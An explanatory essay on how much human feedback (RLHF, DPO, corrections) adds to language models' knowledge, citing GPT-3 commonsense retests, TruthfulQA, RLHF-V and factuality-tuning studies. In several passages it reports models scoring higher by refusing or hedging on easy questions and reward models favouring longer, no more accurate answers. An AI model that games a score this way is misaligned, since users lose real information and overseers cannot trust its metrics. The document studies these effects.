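A reward model can't contain more information from raters than the comparisons it learned from, and it may lose some of that information. Training the language model directly on the comparisons, as DPO does, should therefore work at least as well as using a reward model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods produce equally good models under idealised conditions, one of which is that the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of judgements.

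In practice, training a reward model first gave better results. Swamy and colleagues trained small open models to summarise posts, using the same human comparisons for both methods, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge the results against summaries written by people. The 1.4-billion-parameter model trained by ordinary DPO won 49.7% of the time. In the other method, a reward model ranked 25 new summaries of each post, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. This raised the win rate to 56.1% when training began from the same starting model as ordinary DPO, and to 59.3% when it began from the model that had already gone through DPO, without any new human labels.

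Swamy and colleagues think this happens because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A simple rule takes fewer examples to learn, so a limited set of comparisons is enough to train a decent judge. The search for a good writer can then be limited to those that would score well under a simple rule. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the writer picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the writer's size, and a much larger one did no better.

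They then removed the difference in difficulty between judging and writing summaries in two ways. First they asked for summaries of only two words, which are about as easy to write as to judge, and the reward model's advantage shrank to about one percentage point. Next they scored each summary by how many words it shared, in order, with a hidden summary written by a person. To judge well by that standard, a reward model would need the hidden text, and a model that had the text could copy it. With this scoring, the new round of training gave no improvement.

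These experiments used small models and one kind of task, but their results fit the explanation better than the five others that Swamy and colleagues tested. They also suggest which knowledge of the world should pass best through comparisons. Recognising that a plan for moving a piano ignores the stairs is plausibly easier than writing a good plan, so a reward model could learn to spot the mistake from relatively few comparisons. The lighthouse example is more like the hidden summary, because a reward model that can tell 417 from 418 already has the answer.

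### What more rankings cannot add

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that collecting more comparisons can fail to make up for how uninformative they are, even with an unlimited number from a rater who never makes a mistake.

One way to picture a pretrained model is as a collection of strategies for answering questions. In this picture, further training only changes which strategy the model uses for which question, without adding new ones. The model can't always tell in advance which strategy suits a question best, because it faces far more questions than it can handle individually.

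A simplified version of their example has three questions that look alike to the model, so it has to use the same strategy for all of them. Answering directly scores 1, 1 and 0 points, while answering carefully scores 0.9 each time. The careful strategy is better overall, with 2.7 points to 2. But a rater who compares the answers will prefer the direct one on two of the three questions, so ordinary RLHF will favour the direct strategy.

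More comparisons would only repeat those three results. The rankings would be the same if the careful answers were worth 0, 0 and 0.1 points, and then the direct strategy really would be better. No method that uses only the order of the answers can distinguish the two cases.

According to the general theorem, for any pretrained model and any method of learning from rankings alone, there is some goal on which the trained model falls far short of the best model that training could have produced. The guaranteed shortfall grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies, so a model with 100 times as many strategies can do ten times worse relative to the best. This is a worst case, and rankings can still work well for many goals.

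Developers might get around this by using disagreement among labels to measure the strength of a preference. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that wins more often has a bigger lead. Zhao and colleagues argue that a developer would need to know exactly how disagreement relates to the size of the lead, and can't check this from the labels. They also prove that under a different but equally natural relation, rankings can still lead to very poor results.

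They think the problem is especially serious for reasoning. Models that reason well often backtrack, which means they stop, recheck a step and try again. Most of these checks turn out to be unnecessary, but the model can't predict which ones will matter, so backtracking resembles the careful strategy in the example.

To see how a rater would treat backtracking, Zhao and colleagues took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and selected two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases, both when given OpenAI's published labelling instructions and when simply asked to choose the better answer. This is only indirect evidence about people, but the preference is easy to understand, since a reader with two correct answers has little reason to choose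 the one that backtracks.

Rankings also don't show how serious a factual error is. A rater who prefers an answer for its tidier layout produces the same kind of label as one who rejects an answer that recommends mixing bleach with ammonia. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking raters to flag especially bad answers or to say how much better one answer is than another. In theory, relatively few of these judgements are needed, because the number required grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Raters could also declare a tie unless one answer is significantly better, though that suits only tasks where rough grades are enough. How to collect scores that reliably reflect an answer's quality remains an open question.

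## Physical common sense before and after feedback

Several people asked GPT-3 the same everyday questions before and after OpenAI began training it on human feedback. Their tests were informal, but the published answers make this case unusually well documented. Many of the answers became more sensible. OpenAI also made other changes, so it is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the raters.

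### The failures of 2020

In August 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested GPT-3 by having it continue short stories where most readers could guess what comes next. In one, a dining table was too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 proposed removing the door and cutting it in half with a table saw. When someone with a bad cold in another story added a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drank it, GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."

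Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, published all 157 runs of about 80 prompts. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be hard, and had thrown out any that got a reasonable answer in AI Dungeon, a text game running on a version of GPT-3. The totals therefore don't show how often GPT-3 went wrong on ordinary questions.

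Most prompts went through GPT-3 twice, once at temperature 0 and once at 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks the next token. At 0 it always picks the most probable one, while at 0.7 it sometimes picks less probable ones. Fifteen of the prompts run at both temperatures involve handling household things, such as soup, flour and the dining table. Marcus and Davis judged that GPT-3 succeeded on nine of these at 0 but only two at 0.7.

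GPT-3 failed the dining table story at temperature zero but passed at 0.7, when it suggested taking the table apart. The opposite happened with a story in which someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette and regrets it. At 0.7, GPT-3 changed the subject to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. At zero, it continued with the cigarette butt getting stuck in the glass, which Marcus and Davis accepted. Critics and enthusiasts later retested both stories as examples of what GPT-3 couldn't do, although it had already produced a sensible continuation for each in 2020.

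### Walking downstairs backwards

In *Chatbots* (3 January 2022), the economist Gary Smith reported asking GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. Two answers were yes, one with the explanation that "the spiral stairs curve outwards". One was no, and one was a question about whether he had a TV. Smith concluded that GPT-3 had no idea what the words meant, because it had never experienced the real world.

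On 18 March he asked GPT-3 again, twice, and both answers advised against it. Other answers that day were still poor. According to GPT-3, bananas were easier to catch than an angry cat because they are smaller, and boxes were easier because they are larger. When he asked whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, the reply was that there was no definitive answer. A day later, GPT-3's answers recommended the match and explained that a box is easier to catch because it doesn't move.

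Smith had just read OpenAI's description of InstructGPT, which mentioned a team of about 40 contractors, and inferred in Mind Matters News' *The AI Illusion* that the contractors were probably writing good answers by hand to the questions GPT-3 got wrong. He compared GPT-3 to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. In April, another Mind Matters News article (2022) still explored the idea that a person was feeding GPT-3 its answers.

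OpenAI denied this, telling a reporter that it "does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers". Smith then wrote that he had been mistaken, but he still found the overnight change puzzling. Chance seemed an unlikely explanation, because he had repeated one of the questions on both days and got the same evasive answer every time on the first day and the same good answer every time on the second.

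A change of model explains this better. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), InstructGPT became the default for customers on 27 January, after Smith's first test. OpenAI then announced new versions of GPT-3, including text-davinci-002, in *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities*. A forum post, *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*, dates that release to 15 March, three days before Smith's retest. Someone who put Smith's questions to both versions reported that the answers Smith got on 18 March matched those of the older version, text-davinci-001, and the answers he got on 19 March matched those of the newer one.

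Smith's later results are also evidence against the idea that people wrote GPT-3's answers by hand. On 19 March, its answer was firmly against grading his students with random numbers. By 28 March, the answer was hedged again and included the claim that no one answer fits all situations. A person who had written a good answer would have had no reason to replace it with a worse one.

If the two versions explain the change, Smith made two comparisons without knowing it. The January answers probably came from plain GPT-3, and those of 18 March from a version of it trained on human feedback. That version no longer gave the dangerous advice about the stairs, but it also hedged on easy questions, much as InstructGPT refused to predict what a cannonball does to a pumpkin. The better answers of 19 March came from a model that differed from the 18 March version in more than its feedback training.

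### The retests of June 2022

The blogger Scott Alexander credited the improvement to bigger models rather than hidden workers. In *My Bet* (Alexander, 2022), he reran six of Marcus and Davis's published failures on a newer GPT-3 and scored it 4.5 out of 6. This time, GPT-3 suggested taking the legs off the table to move it. He gave half a point for a story about a defence lawyer whose only clean outfit is a bathing suit, because GPT-3 recognised that a bathing suit is not court attire but suggested that the court might be lenient. The clear failure was a story about buying a present for Jack, who already has a top, in which GPT-3 suggested that he would like a bottom.

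Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that a test of only old failures can detect improvement but not deterioration. Such a test can also make an unchanged model seem to improve. Suppose a model gets every prompt right half of the time. If you rerun six prompts it got wrong, you should expect it to get three right, and it will get four or more right about a third of the time. Alexander's result is only a little better than that.

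Davis and Marcus therefore reran all 80 prompts on text-davinci-002. They counted 40 successes (50%, against 45% in 2020), 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. Even if each run were an independent draw, chance alone would produce a gap that large about half the time.

But this comparison mixes temperatures. About half of the 2020 runs used a temperature of zero, while all the 2022 runs used 0.7. The fifteen household prompts make it possible to separate the two:

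| Fifteen household prompts | Successes | Flawed | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, temperature 0 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| 2020, temperature 0.7 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| 2022, temperature 0.7 | 6 | 2 | 7 |

At the same temperature, successes rose from two to six, so the overall totals may hide a real improvement. But the older model did even better when it gave its most probable continuation, so much of the apparent progress may come from the newer model giving its sensible answers more reliably. Fifteen prompts are very few, though, and the other sampling settings differed. Marcus and Davis had also picked prompts that a version of GPT-3 had failed, which would make almost any different model look better by comparison.

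The answers about grape juice changed more clearly. In 2020, GPT-3 treated the juice as harmful in all four runs, including two in which the prompt was missing a word. In the completion Alexander got in 2022, the character took a sip to see whether the juice spoiled the taste. The answer Davis and Marcus got was that the drink wouldn't taste great but would probably be fine, and they marked it as flawed.

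The style of the answers changed more than the success rate. Davis and Marcus found far fewer bizarre answers and digressions. The answers also varied less. When they and Alexander separately ran the story about the lawyer, the first fifteen words of the two answers were almost the same. The remaining errors were less obvious. In a story about a bowl of cold tomato soup, the soup was too hot for the diner's fingers, and GPT-3 repeatedly suggested eating it with a fork.

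Some of GPT-3's answers got worse between 2020 and 2022. Given six frogs on a log, with two leaving and three joining, it correctly answered seven in 2020 but gave five in 2022. In its 2020 answer about a drink containing a teaspoon of suntan lotion, generated at temperature zero, the drinker ended up in hospital, while in its 2022 answer the lotion had no effect on the smell or taste. Davis and Marcus point out that developers improve a model's average performance on whatever they measure, and nothing guarantees that a later version will still solve every problem an earlier one did.

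### What training the newer model had

These results come from models trained by imitation, so they are not evidence about RLHF. In a footnote to its January announcement, OpenAI wrote that the InstructGPT models it offered to customers used the same feedback data as its research models, with a "similar but slightly different training method". According to its later index of models, OpenAI trained both text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 to imitate demonstrations written by people and answers from its models that raters had given 7 out of 7.

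*How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, by Scale AI, through which OpenAI hired some of its contractors, describes text-davinci-002 in the same way. It adds that the next version, text-davinci-003, was the one OpenAI trained with PPO against a reward model. So the best-known examples of feedback repairing GPT-3's common sense probably involved no reinforcement learning at that stage. A reward model could still have had an indirect effect, because the highly rated answers came from a mix of earlier models, some of which may have gone through RLHF.

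Imitating only the top-rated answers is a kind of filter. If a model learned the filtered answers to a prompt perfectly, its new probabilities would be

π₇(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × q(y|x) / Z(x)

where π₀(y|x) is the probability that the model supplying the answers gives answer y to prompt x, and q(y|x) is the chance that a rater gives that answer a 7. Z(x) again makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula has the same form as the ideal solution for RLHF, with q in place of exp(reward/β).

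In Smith's January test, one of the four answers about the stairs was right, which gives a rough starting rate of 25%. Suppose that raters give top marks to 60% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Keeping only the answers with top marks leaves 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15 of all answers as right ones and 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0375 as wrong ones. This filtering raises the probability of a right answer from 25% to 80% without anyone explaining stairs to the model. A second round would raise it to 98%.

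OpenAI gave much the same explanation, describing the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to draw out through prompting alone. It reasoned that the training could teach the model little new because it took less than 2% as much compute and data as pretraining. A demonstration can still contain a new fact, but with so little training, new facts are unlikely to explain a broad improvement.

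Alexander found another way feedback could help without correcting any physical facts. He gave the newer GPT-3 a story in which someone leaves their keys in a pub and goes home, ending with "My keys are now". The model continued "in my purse". When he posed the same situation as a question and answer, it correctly answered that the keys were on the table in the bar. Alexander defends the first continuation because people who write "now" in a sentence like that usually mean that the keys have moved. Pretraining teaches a model to continue a story plausibly. Feedback that teaches it to treat prompts as questions with right answers could therefore correct many physical errors, even if no rater ever saw a question about keys.

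But text-davinci-002 also started from a different pretrained model. Text-davinci-001 was built on GPT-3, while text-davinci-002 was built on code-davinci-002, which OpenAI had pretrained on a mixture of text and computer code from before late 2021. Better pretraining could have made the right answers more common even without feedback. Alexander's explanation has a similar problem, because the newer model had also gone through feedback training, which could have improved its answers whether or not its size changed.

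### Telling a patched answer from a learned rule

After GPT-3 recommended a match for the campfire, Smith asked whether a box or a match was better for starting a fire. GPT-3 wrote that there was no definitive answer and that the choice depended on the type of wood. Smith took this as confirmation that someone had fixed the answer to the original question by hand.

Rewording a question is the right way to test whether the model learned something about what lights a fire or someone merely stored an answer to the campfire question. Answers to new wordings should improve only if the model learned. But one rewording can't show which happened. Smith reports no answer from the older model to the box question, so readers can't tell whether the answer improved. "Box" also isn't as absurd as "bat", since matches come in boxes and cardboard burns.

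A better test would use many new wordings, put each of them to both models many times, and measure how much of the improvement carries over:

carry-over = (new model's score on rewordings − old model's score on rewordings) / (new model's score on the original − old model's score on the original)

Suppose the old model is right 30% of the time on every wording, and the new one is right 95% of the time on the original wording. If the new model scores 30% on the rewordings, the carry-over is zero, and training seems to have corrected only the original wording. If it scores 90%, the carry-over is 92%, which suggests the model learned a rule. If it scores 60%, the carry-over is 46%, meaning the model learned something, but only narrowly.

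Including similar-looking questions with different answers also helps. A model that has only learned to write "a match" whenever both words appear will give the same answer when asked what to use to hit a baseball.

The evidence from 2022 is mixed. Alexander tested nine older prompts that GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, had failed, along with a similar example for each, and found no sign that OpenAI had added answers by hand. People who repeated the campfire question sometimes got "a match" and sometimes "either a match or a bat", whereas a stored answer would not vary. But one user who asked whether grape juice tastes better with sour milk got the same firm no every time, even at the highest temperature. When he reworded the question, GPT-3 wrote that he could add sour milk if he enjoyed the taste.

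GPT-3 more reliably generalised a bad habit of answering clear-cut questions with a phrase that suits many uncertain ones. When Smith asked whether he could run faster while holding his feet, and whether he could climb a rope faster while holding his ears with both hands, GPT-3 wrote both times that there was no guarantee, "but it's worth a try!"

A model can also improve because the test was in its training data. Marcus and Davis had put their prompts online in 2020, with comments on what GPT-3 should have written. For the dining table, they suggested tipping it on its side or taking off the legs. In 2022 Davis and Marcus got an answer that turned the table sideways, and Alexander got one that removed the legs. Pretraining on web text up to late 2021 could have included that page, though these are also the obvious solutions, so the match is weak evidence that it did. The pretraining text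 could not have included Smith's article about the stairs, which appeared later.

### Everyday physics in 2026

As of 2026, these questions and discussions of their answers have been on the web for years, so a correct answer from a current model is weak evidence that it could handle a new situation of the same kind. Models still get new questions wrong, as they did with Wu and colleagues' car-wash problems in 2026, often despite having the relevant common sense.

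In Alexander's example of the keys, too, a model gave the right answer in one format and the wrong one in another. Feedback should work well on such errors, because the model can already produce the right answer. They probably persist partly because a misleading detail can take endless forms, and correcting the model on one may only partly help with the next. For example, a rater who corrects the answer about the car wash may do little to improve the answer to a question about taking a flat tyre to a garage.

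Human feedback should not get all the credit for improvements since GPT-3, because developers have also changed pretraining and the rest of post-training. The image captions that Kamath and colleagues collected are more direct evidence of what people can add, but those annotators wrote descriptions rather than ranking answers.

A developer could isolate the effect of raters by training two copies of one pretrained model, the first with their feedback on everyday physical questions and the second with the same amount of feedback on unrelated ones. Both copies would then answer the same new questions, many times each and at the same temperature. The January and March versions that Smith tested probably came closest to such a comparison, but he asked about the stairs only six times in all.

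## Factual errors before and after feedback

In the retests of GPT-3, feedback was not the only change to the model. In better controlled tests of factual errors, researchers start from one model, vary the feedback and count the false statements. Many of these tests found large improvements. But some of the improvements came without anyone saying which statements were true, so a large improvement does not show that much human knowledge reached the model.

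### Common myths and invented details

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions that tend to draw answers based on popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They used models trained to grade the answers, and reported how many were true and how many were both true and informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative.

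They ran the test with six example questions and answers in the prompt, and again with an added instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. These are the results for the largest models:

| Model | True | True and informative | True, with the instruction | True and informative, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% | 43.8% | 24.2% |
| Trained on demonstrations only | 51.5% | 27.1% | 85.2% | 20.6% |
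| Also trained with PPO | 75.5% | 75.2% | 94.4% | 58.8% |
| InstructGPT (PPO mixed with pretraining text) | 71.2% | 68.9% | 61.0% | 31.5% |

Demonstrations made the model's answers true far more often, but useful only slightly more often. Most of the gain in usefulness came with reinforcement learning against the reward model. As with Marcus and Davis's prompts, some of the questions were in the test because GPT-3 had failed them, but the improvement on the others was only a couple of percentage points smaller.

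Web text probably contains both these popular myths and their corrections, so feedback may only have made the model favour the corrections.

Ouyang and colleagues also had raters look for invented content in tasks such as summarising, where the prompt contains all the information the model needs. GPT-3 added unsupported information in 41% of its answers and InstructGPT in 21%, averaged over models of different sizes. Raters could find these errors by comparing the answer with the prompt, so they could correct the model's tendency to invent content without knowing the subject.

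### Three ways to score higher

The two right-hand columns of the table show how a truthfulness score can mislead. With the instruction, the share of the PPO model's answers that were true rose from 75.5% to 94.4%, but the share that gave the user any information fell from 75.2% to 58.8%, because many of the extra true answers were refusals.

Suppose a model makes 20 statements and 12 are true, for a score of 60%. It could reach 80% by replacing four false statements with true ones. It could also reach 80% by leaving out five false statements, because 12 of the remaining 15 would be true. If the statements are answers to 20 separate questions and the test counts refusals as truthful, it could also reach 80% by declining to answer four questions it would have got wrong.

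All of these changes reduce the number of errors the user sees, but only an increase in true statements gives the user more information. A percentage alone can't show which change took place, so the most useful experiments report true statements, false statements and refusals separately.

### Raters correct descriptions of pictures

The clearest case of people supplying what a model's answers lacked comes from models that describe images. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, worked with Muffin, a model that accepts pictures and text and is built on a 13-billion-parameter language model. Muffin often described things that were not in the picture. Human annotators looked at each picture, found the wrong parts of Muffin's answer and rewrote them.

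They corrected about 1,400 answers, changing an average of 2.65 segments in each, or roughly 3,700 in all. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. Most of the rest concerned attributes such as colour, or what someone in the picture was doing.

Each original answer and its corrected version then became a pair for a variant of DPO. Ordinary DPO gives every token in an answer the same weight, although most of the text in these pairs was identical. Yu and colleagues gave the corrected tokens five times the weight of the others:

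score = (sum of log p over unchanged tokens + 5 × sum of log p over corrected tokens) / (number of unchanged tokens + 5 × number of corrected tokens)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to each token. If six of an answer's 60 tokens are corrections, they account for 36% of the weight instead of 10%.

To measure the effect, people checked the models' answers to 146 questions about pictures. Before the correction stage, Yu and colleagues had also trained Muffin on VQAv2, a large set of questions about pictures with short human answers. They tested a version that had only this training, so its effect can be separated from that of the corrections.

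| Share of answers with an invented detail | Any kind | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 74.7% | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% |
| With VQAv2 training only | 65.1% | 34.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| With VQAv2 training and corrections | 55.5% | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% |

In their abstract, Yu and colleagues report a 34.8% reduction in hallucination, which is the relative fall in errors about objects alone. For errors of any kind, the relative fall was 26%, and half of it came before the model learned from any corrections. VQAv2 training also accounts for most of the fall in errors about numbers, but it did not reduce errors about objects or positions, so the corrections probably caused those improvements. The sample is small. After the last step, training on the corrections, 14 fewer of the 146 answers contained an error of any kind.

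The extra weight on corrected words seems to have made little difference. With ordinary DPO on the same pairs, 57.5% of the 146 answers had an error, three more answers than with the extra weight, and the rate for objects was the same.

Yu and colleagues also replaced their corrections with 2,200 human rankings from another project. Just 200 corrected answers reduced errors about as much as roughly ten times as many rankings. This fits the earlier argument that a correction contains far more information than a comparison. But the rankings compared another model's answers, while the corrections addressed Muffin's own mistakes, so the form of the feedback wasn't the only difference.

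The model does not seem to have improved merely by saying less. Its informativeness score on one test rose from 33.4 to 40.0, though its score for detailed descriptions on another fell from 79.7 to 75.3. Yu and colleagues don't report how many true details the descriptions contained before and after feedback, which would settle the question.

The annotators could tell Muffin the time on a clock in one photograph, but that wouldn't help it read a different clock. The test used other pictures, so Muffin must have learned something more general from the feedback. It may have learned to rely more on the image and less on what such images usually contain.

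Models often report a person who isn't there in a picture of a street, presumably because streets usually have people in them. Yu and colleagues tested this kind of guessing by comparing how often models invented common objects in general with how often they invented them in four kinds of scene where they would be expected. LLaVA-1.5, an openly released model, invented them 9.2 percentage points more often in the expected scenes, and OpenAI's GPT-4V 5.0 points more often. For the corrected model, the difference was 1.7 points. Yu and colleagues give no figure for Muffin before the corrections, so the comparison can't show that the corrections caused the smaller difference.

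### Giving the reward model the facts

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, used comparisons instead. They spent about $3,000 to collect 10,000 judgements on pairs of answers about images. They told crowd workers to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations, and to consider helpfulness only if neither answer had any.

They then trained LLaVA, another model that handles images, against a reward model based on these judgements. The reward model received the picture as input, but it was sometimes too weak to detect that an answer described something that wasn't there. Sun and colleagues therefore also gave it information that people had written earlier, such as five captions for the picture. With the caption "a motorcycle parked by the road", the reward model can more easily penalise an answer that mentions a rider.

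"Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF" measured hallucination with 96 questions designed to make an earlier version of LLaVA fail. GPT-4 graded the answers against human ones, with higher scores being better. Ordinary RLHF left the hallucination score at 1.8, although it raised the score on a test of general answer quality from 86.3 to 93.4. When the reward model was also given facts about each image, such as captions, the hallucination score rose to 2.1 and the quality score to 94.1.

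Sun and colleagues attribute the failure of ordinary RLHF to longer answers, which the reward model scored higher even though they were no more accurate. The raters had put accuracy first, but a reward model can't reliably apply that standard if it can't check an answer against the picture.

The version that scored 2.1 also included penalties for long answers and for contradicting known answers, so the improvement doesn't come from captions alone. Sun and colleagues also warn that short or evasive answers can do well on their hallucination test. For example, when they fine-tuned LLaVA with only yes-or-no questions added to its usual training data, its hallucination score rose from 1.3 to 2.0, almost as high as their best result with a model of this size, but its general quality score fell from 81.0 to 30.4.

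### More accurate without human verdicts

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) replaced human raters with software that judged which of two answers was more accurate, and used the resulting pairs for DPO. They did this because checking facts by hand is slow, citing professional fact-checkers who needed about nine minutes for one short biography.

They took the answers from Llama-1, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, which wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. GPT-3.5 split every biography into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951". Tian and colleagues then scored the claims in two ways:

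- One method used a small language model to check whether the person's Wikipedia article supported each claim. A biography's score was the share of its claims that passed.
- The other consulted no outside source. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, and Llama-1 answered it 20 times. If 15 of the 20 answers agreed, the claim scored 0.75. A biography's score was the average over its claims.

The second method works because a model tends to give the same answer repeatedly when it is right and varied answers when it is guessing. It fails when the model makes the same error consistently, because that error would score as highly as a fact.

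Tian and colleagues tested the trained models on 59 people who were not in the training data. They also applied the method to Llama-2-Chat, a later Meta model already trained with RLHF on human preferences.

| Starting model and training | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, imitation only | 13.8 | 12.2 | 57% |
| Llama-1, pairs checked against Wikipedia | 14.8 | 3.8 | 81% |
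| Llama-1, pairs chosen by confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 | 78% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.0 | 6.4 | 75% |
| Llama-2-Chat, pairs checked against Wikipedia | 19.9 | 4.1 | 83% |
| Llama-2-Chat, pairs chosen by confidence | 20.9 | 4.8 | 81% |

For Llama-1, the two methods produced similar percentages of true claims. Training on Wikipedia-checked pairs removed more than two thirds of the false claims and added about one true claim per biography. Training on confidence removed slightly more false claims but also about three true ones per biography, so the model became more accurate mainly by making fewer claims.

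Llama-2-Chat did better, with even the confidence method raising its number of true claims and reducing its number of false ones. Nobody had given the model new information about the people in the test, so an increase in true claims doesn't prove that feedback taught a model new facts.

The Wikipedia checks didn't supply those facts either. They only determined which of two biographies already written by Llama-1 was preferred in training, and those biographies were about people who weren't in the test. Checking a claim about Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace can help teach the model to prefer the kind of claim it usually gets right, but not where somebody else was born.

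These results depend on automatic counts, but human evaluators largely confirmed them. When they checked Llama-1's biographies against Wikipedia, they found that training on the Wikipedia-checked pairs had raised the share of true claims from 58% to 85%. For questions about medical conditions, the share rose from 66% to 84%. The confidence method was less dependable on the medical questions, where Llama-1 made more true claims but also more false ones, and the share that was true barely changed.

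People influenced these experiments indirectly, by writing Wikipedia and by giving the feedback used to train GPT-3.5. But no rater judged answers for the training done in the experiments themselves, and the confidence method used no text that stated the right answers. At least some of the gain in accuracy after feedback must therefore come from better use of what a model already stores. The same process could account for part of the improvement in experiments with human raters, so their before-and-after scores can't measure how much the raters taught the model.

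The headline result, a 58% lower error rate on biographies than Llama-2-Chat's, also combines two changes, because the model compared with Llama-2-Chat was a version of Llama-2 that had factuality tuning and lacked Meta's RLHF. Its biographies contained an average of 2.0 false claims instead of 6.4, but also fewer true ones (17.1 instead of 19.0).

### When better text makes a model worse

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that training a model on more accurate answers can make it less accurate, which suggests that feedback does not pass on facts directly.

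In their first experiment, Lin and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 that had not yet had any feedback training. About 39% of its claims were true when it wrote biographies unaided, and 55% were true when software looked up relevant documents and added them to the prompt. The researchers then built preference pairs of biographies for 500 people, with one written from the documents as the better answer and an unaided one as the worse answer.

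After DPO on these pairs, only 23.5% of the model's claims about new people were true. The average number of false claims per biography rose from 22.0 to 34.9, while true claims fell from 14.4 to 12.7. But when both answers in each pair were the model's own, selected by an automatic fact check, 41.6% of its claims were true. Training the model to imitate the better-informed biographies also worked slightly less well than training it to imitate its own, with 35.7% of claims true compared with 37.9%.

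Lin and colleagues think this happened because the better biographies contained facts the model didn't have. Without the documents, it could learn to write in the same detail but had to make the details up. Sun and colleagues suggest a similar cause for errors by models that describe pictures: the people who write the training answers don't know what the model can make out in an image, so imitating them teaches it to guess.

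This matters for human demonstrations too, because people also know things that the model doesn't. Lin and colleagues tested a remedy on the largest Llama-2 (70 billion parameters). They began with 3,200 instructions and the best human answers to them. For instructions that called for facts, they replaced the human answers with ones the pretrained model had written. They kept the human answers for other requests, such as one for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. In the DPO stage, they added pairs of the model's answers, selected by an automatic fact check.

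The resulting model's biographies scored 5.6 points higher for accuracy than those of a model with standard training, and it followed instructions about as well. The model therefore did better on factual questions with fewer human answers. Lin and colleagues also found that it gave less detailed answers about unfamiliar subjects, so some of the gain probably came from making fewer claims.

The result concerns training on a few hundred or a few thousand answers and testing on other subjects, where the facts in the training answers are of no use. It doesn't show that a model can never learn a fact from a demonstration, and whether repeated training can store those facts is a separate question.

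### Later methods and the cost of refusals

Later work has mostly continued with automatic checks. A longer answer usually contains both true and false sentences, so ordinary DPO also reinforces the mistakes in the preferred answer. *Mask-DPO* (2025) checks every sentence automatically, and the model learns only from the correct sentences in the preferred answer and the incorrect ones in the rejected answer. Yu and colleagues' annotators had dealt with the same problem by rewriting the wrong parts.

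Two papers try to improve the preference pairs used in training. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) uses true-or-false labels to correct pairs in ordinary preference data in which the preferred answer is the less accurate one. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) combines several automatic measures, none of them reliable alone, to decide which of two summaries is better.

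In *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) counted refusals separately. They gave LLaVA-1.5 questions that require knowledge about what a picture shows, such as facts about a rare species, and sampled ten answers to each. If at least seven were right, as happened for about 60% of the questions, they treated the answer as known and trained the model to prefer the right answer to "I don't know". Otherwise they trained it to prefer "I don't know" to one of its wrong answers.

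Their main score, the truthful rate, is the percentage of questions the model either answers correctly or declines when it doesn't know the answer. Before training, the smaller of their two models answered 45.8% of the test questions correctly and properly declined 1.8%, for a truthful rate of 47.6%. Training it to imitate the preferred replies raised the truthful rate to 67.1%, but right answers fell by a quarter, to 34.4%, so the whole improvement came from refusals.

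When Song and colleagues followed imitation with DPO, the truthful rate fell to 57.4%, but the model answered 51.9% of the questions correctly, more than before any training. That is still below the 60% of questions it had usually got right when sampled ten times, so the model could have made this gain without learning any new facts. A user who wants as many answers as possible would choose the DPO version.

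## New facts or better use of stored ones

A model whose answers improve after feedback may have gained new facts, or it may have got better at using facts it picked up in pretraining. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, separate the two by writing the chance of a right answer as a product:

P(right answer) = P(model stores the fact) × P(model gives the fact when asked, if it stores it)

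Storing a fact means putting it into the model's weights, and eliciting it means getting the model to use it when asked. Suppose a model stores 60% of the facts in a test and produces 70% of those on request, for a score of 42%. Feedback that raised the 70% to 95% would lift the score to 57% without adding any facts. Lucky guesses aside, the score can't pass 60% unless the model stores more of the facts.

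### Checking what a model stores

Researchers can't read facts directly from a model's weights, so they usually ask the model the same question many times. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked a version of Google's PaLM 2 each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones.

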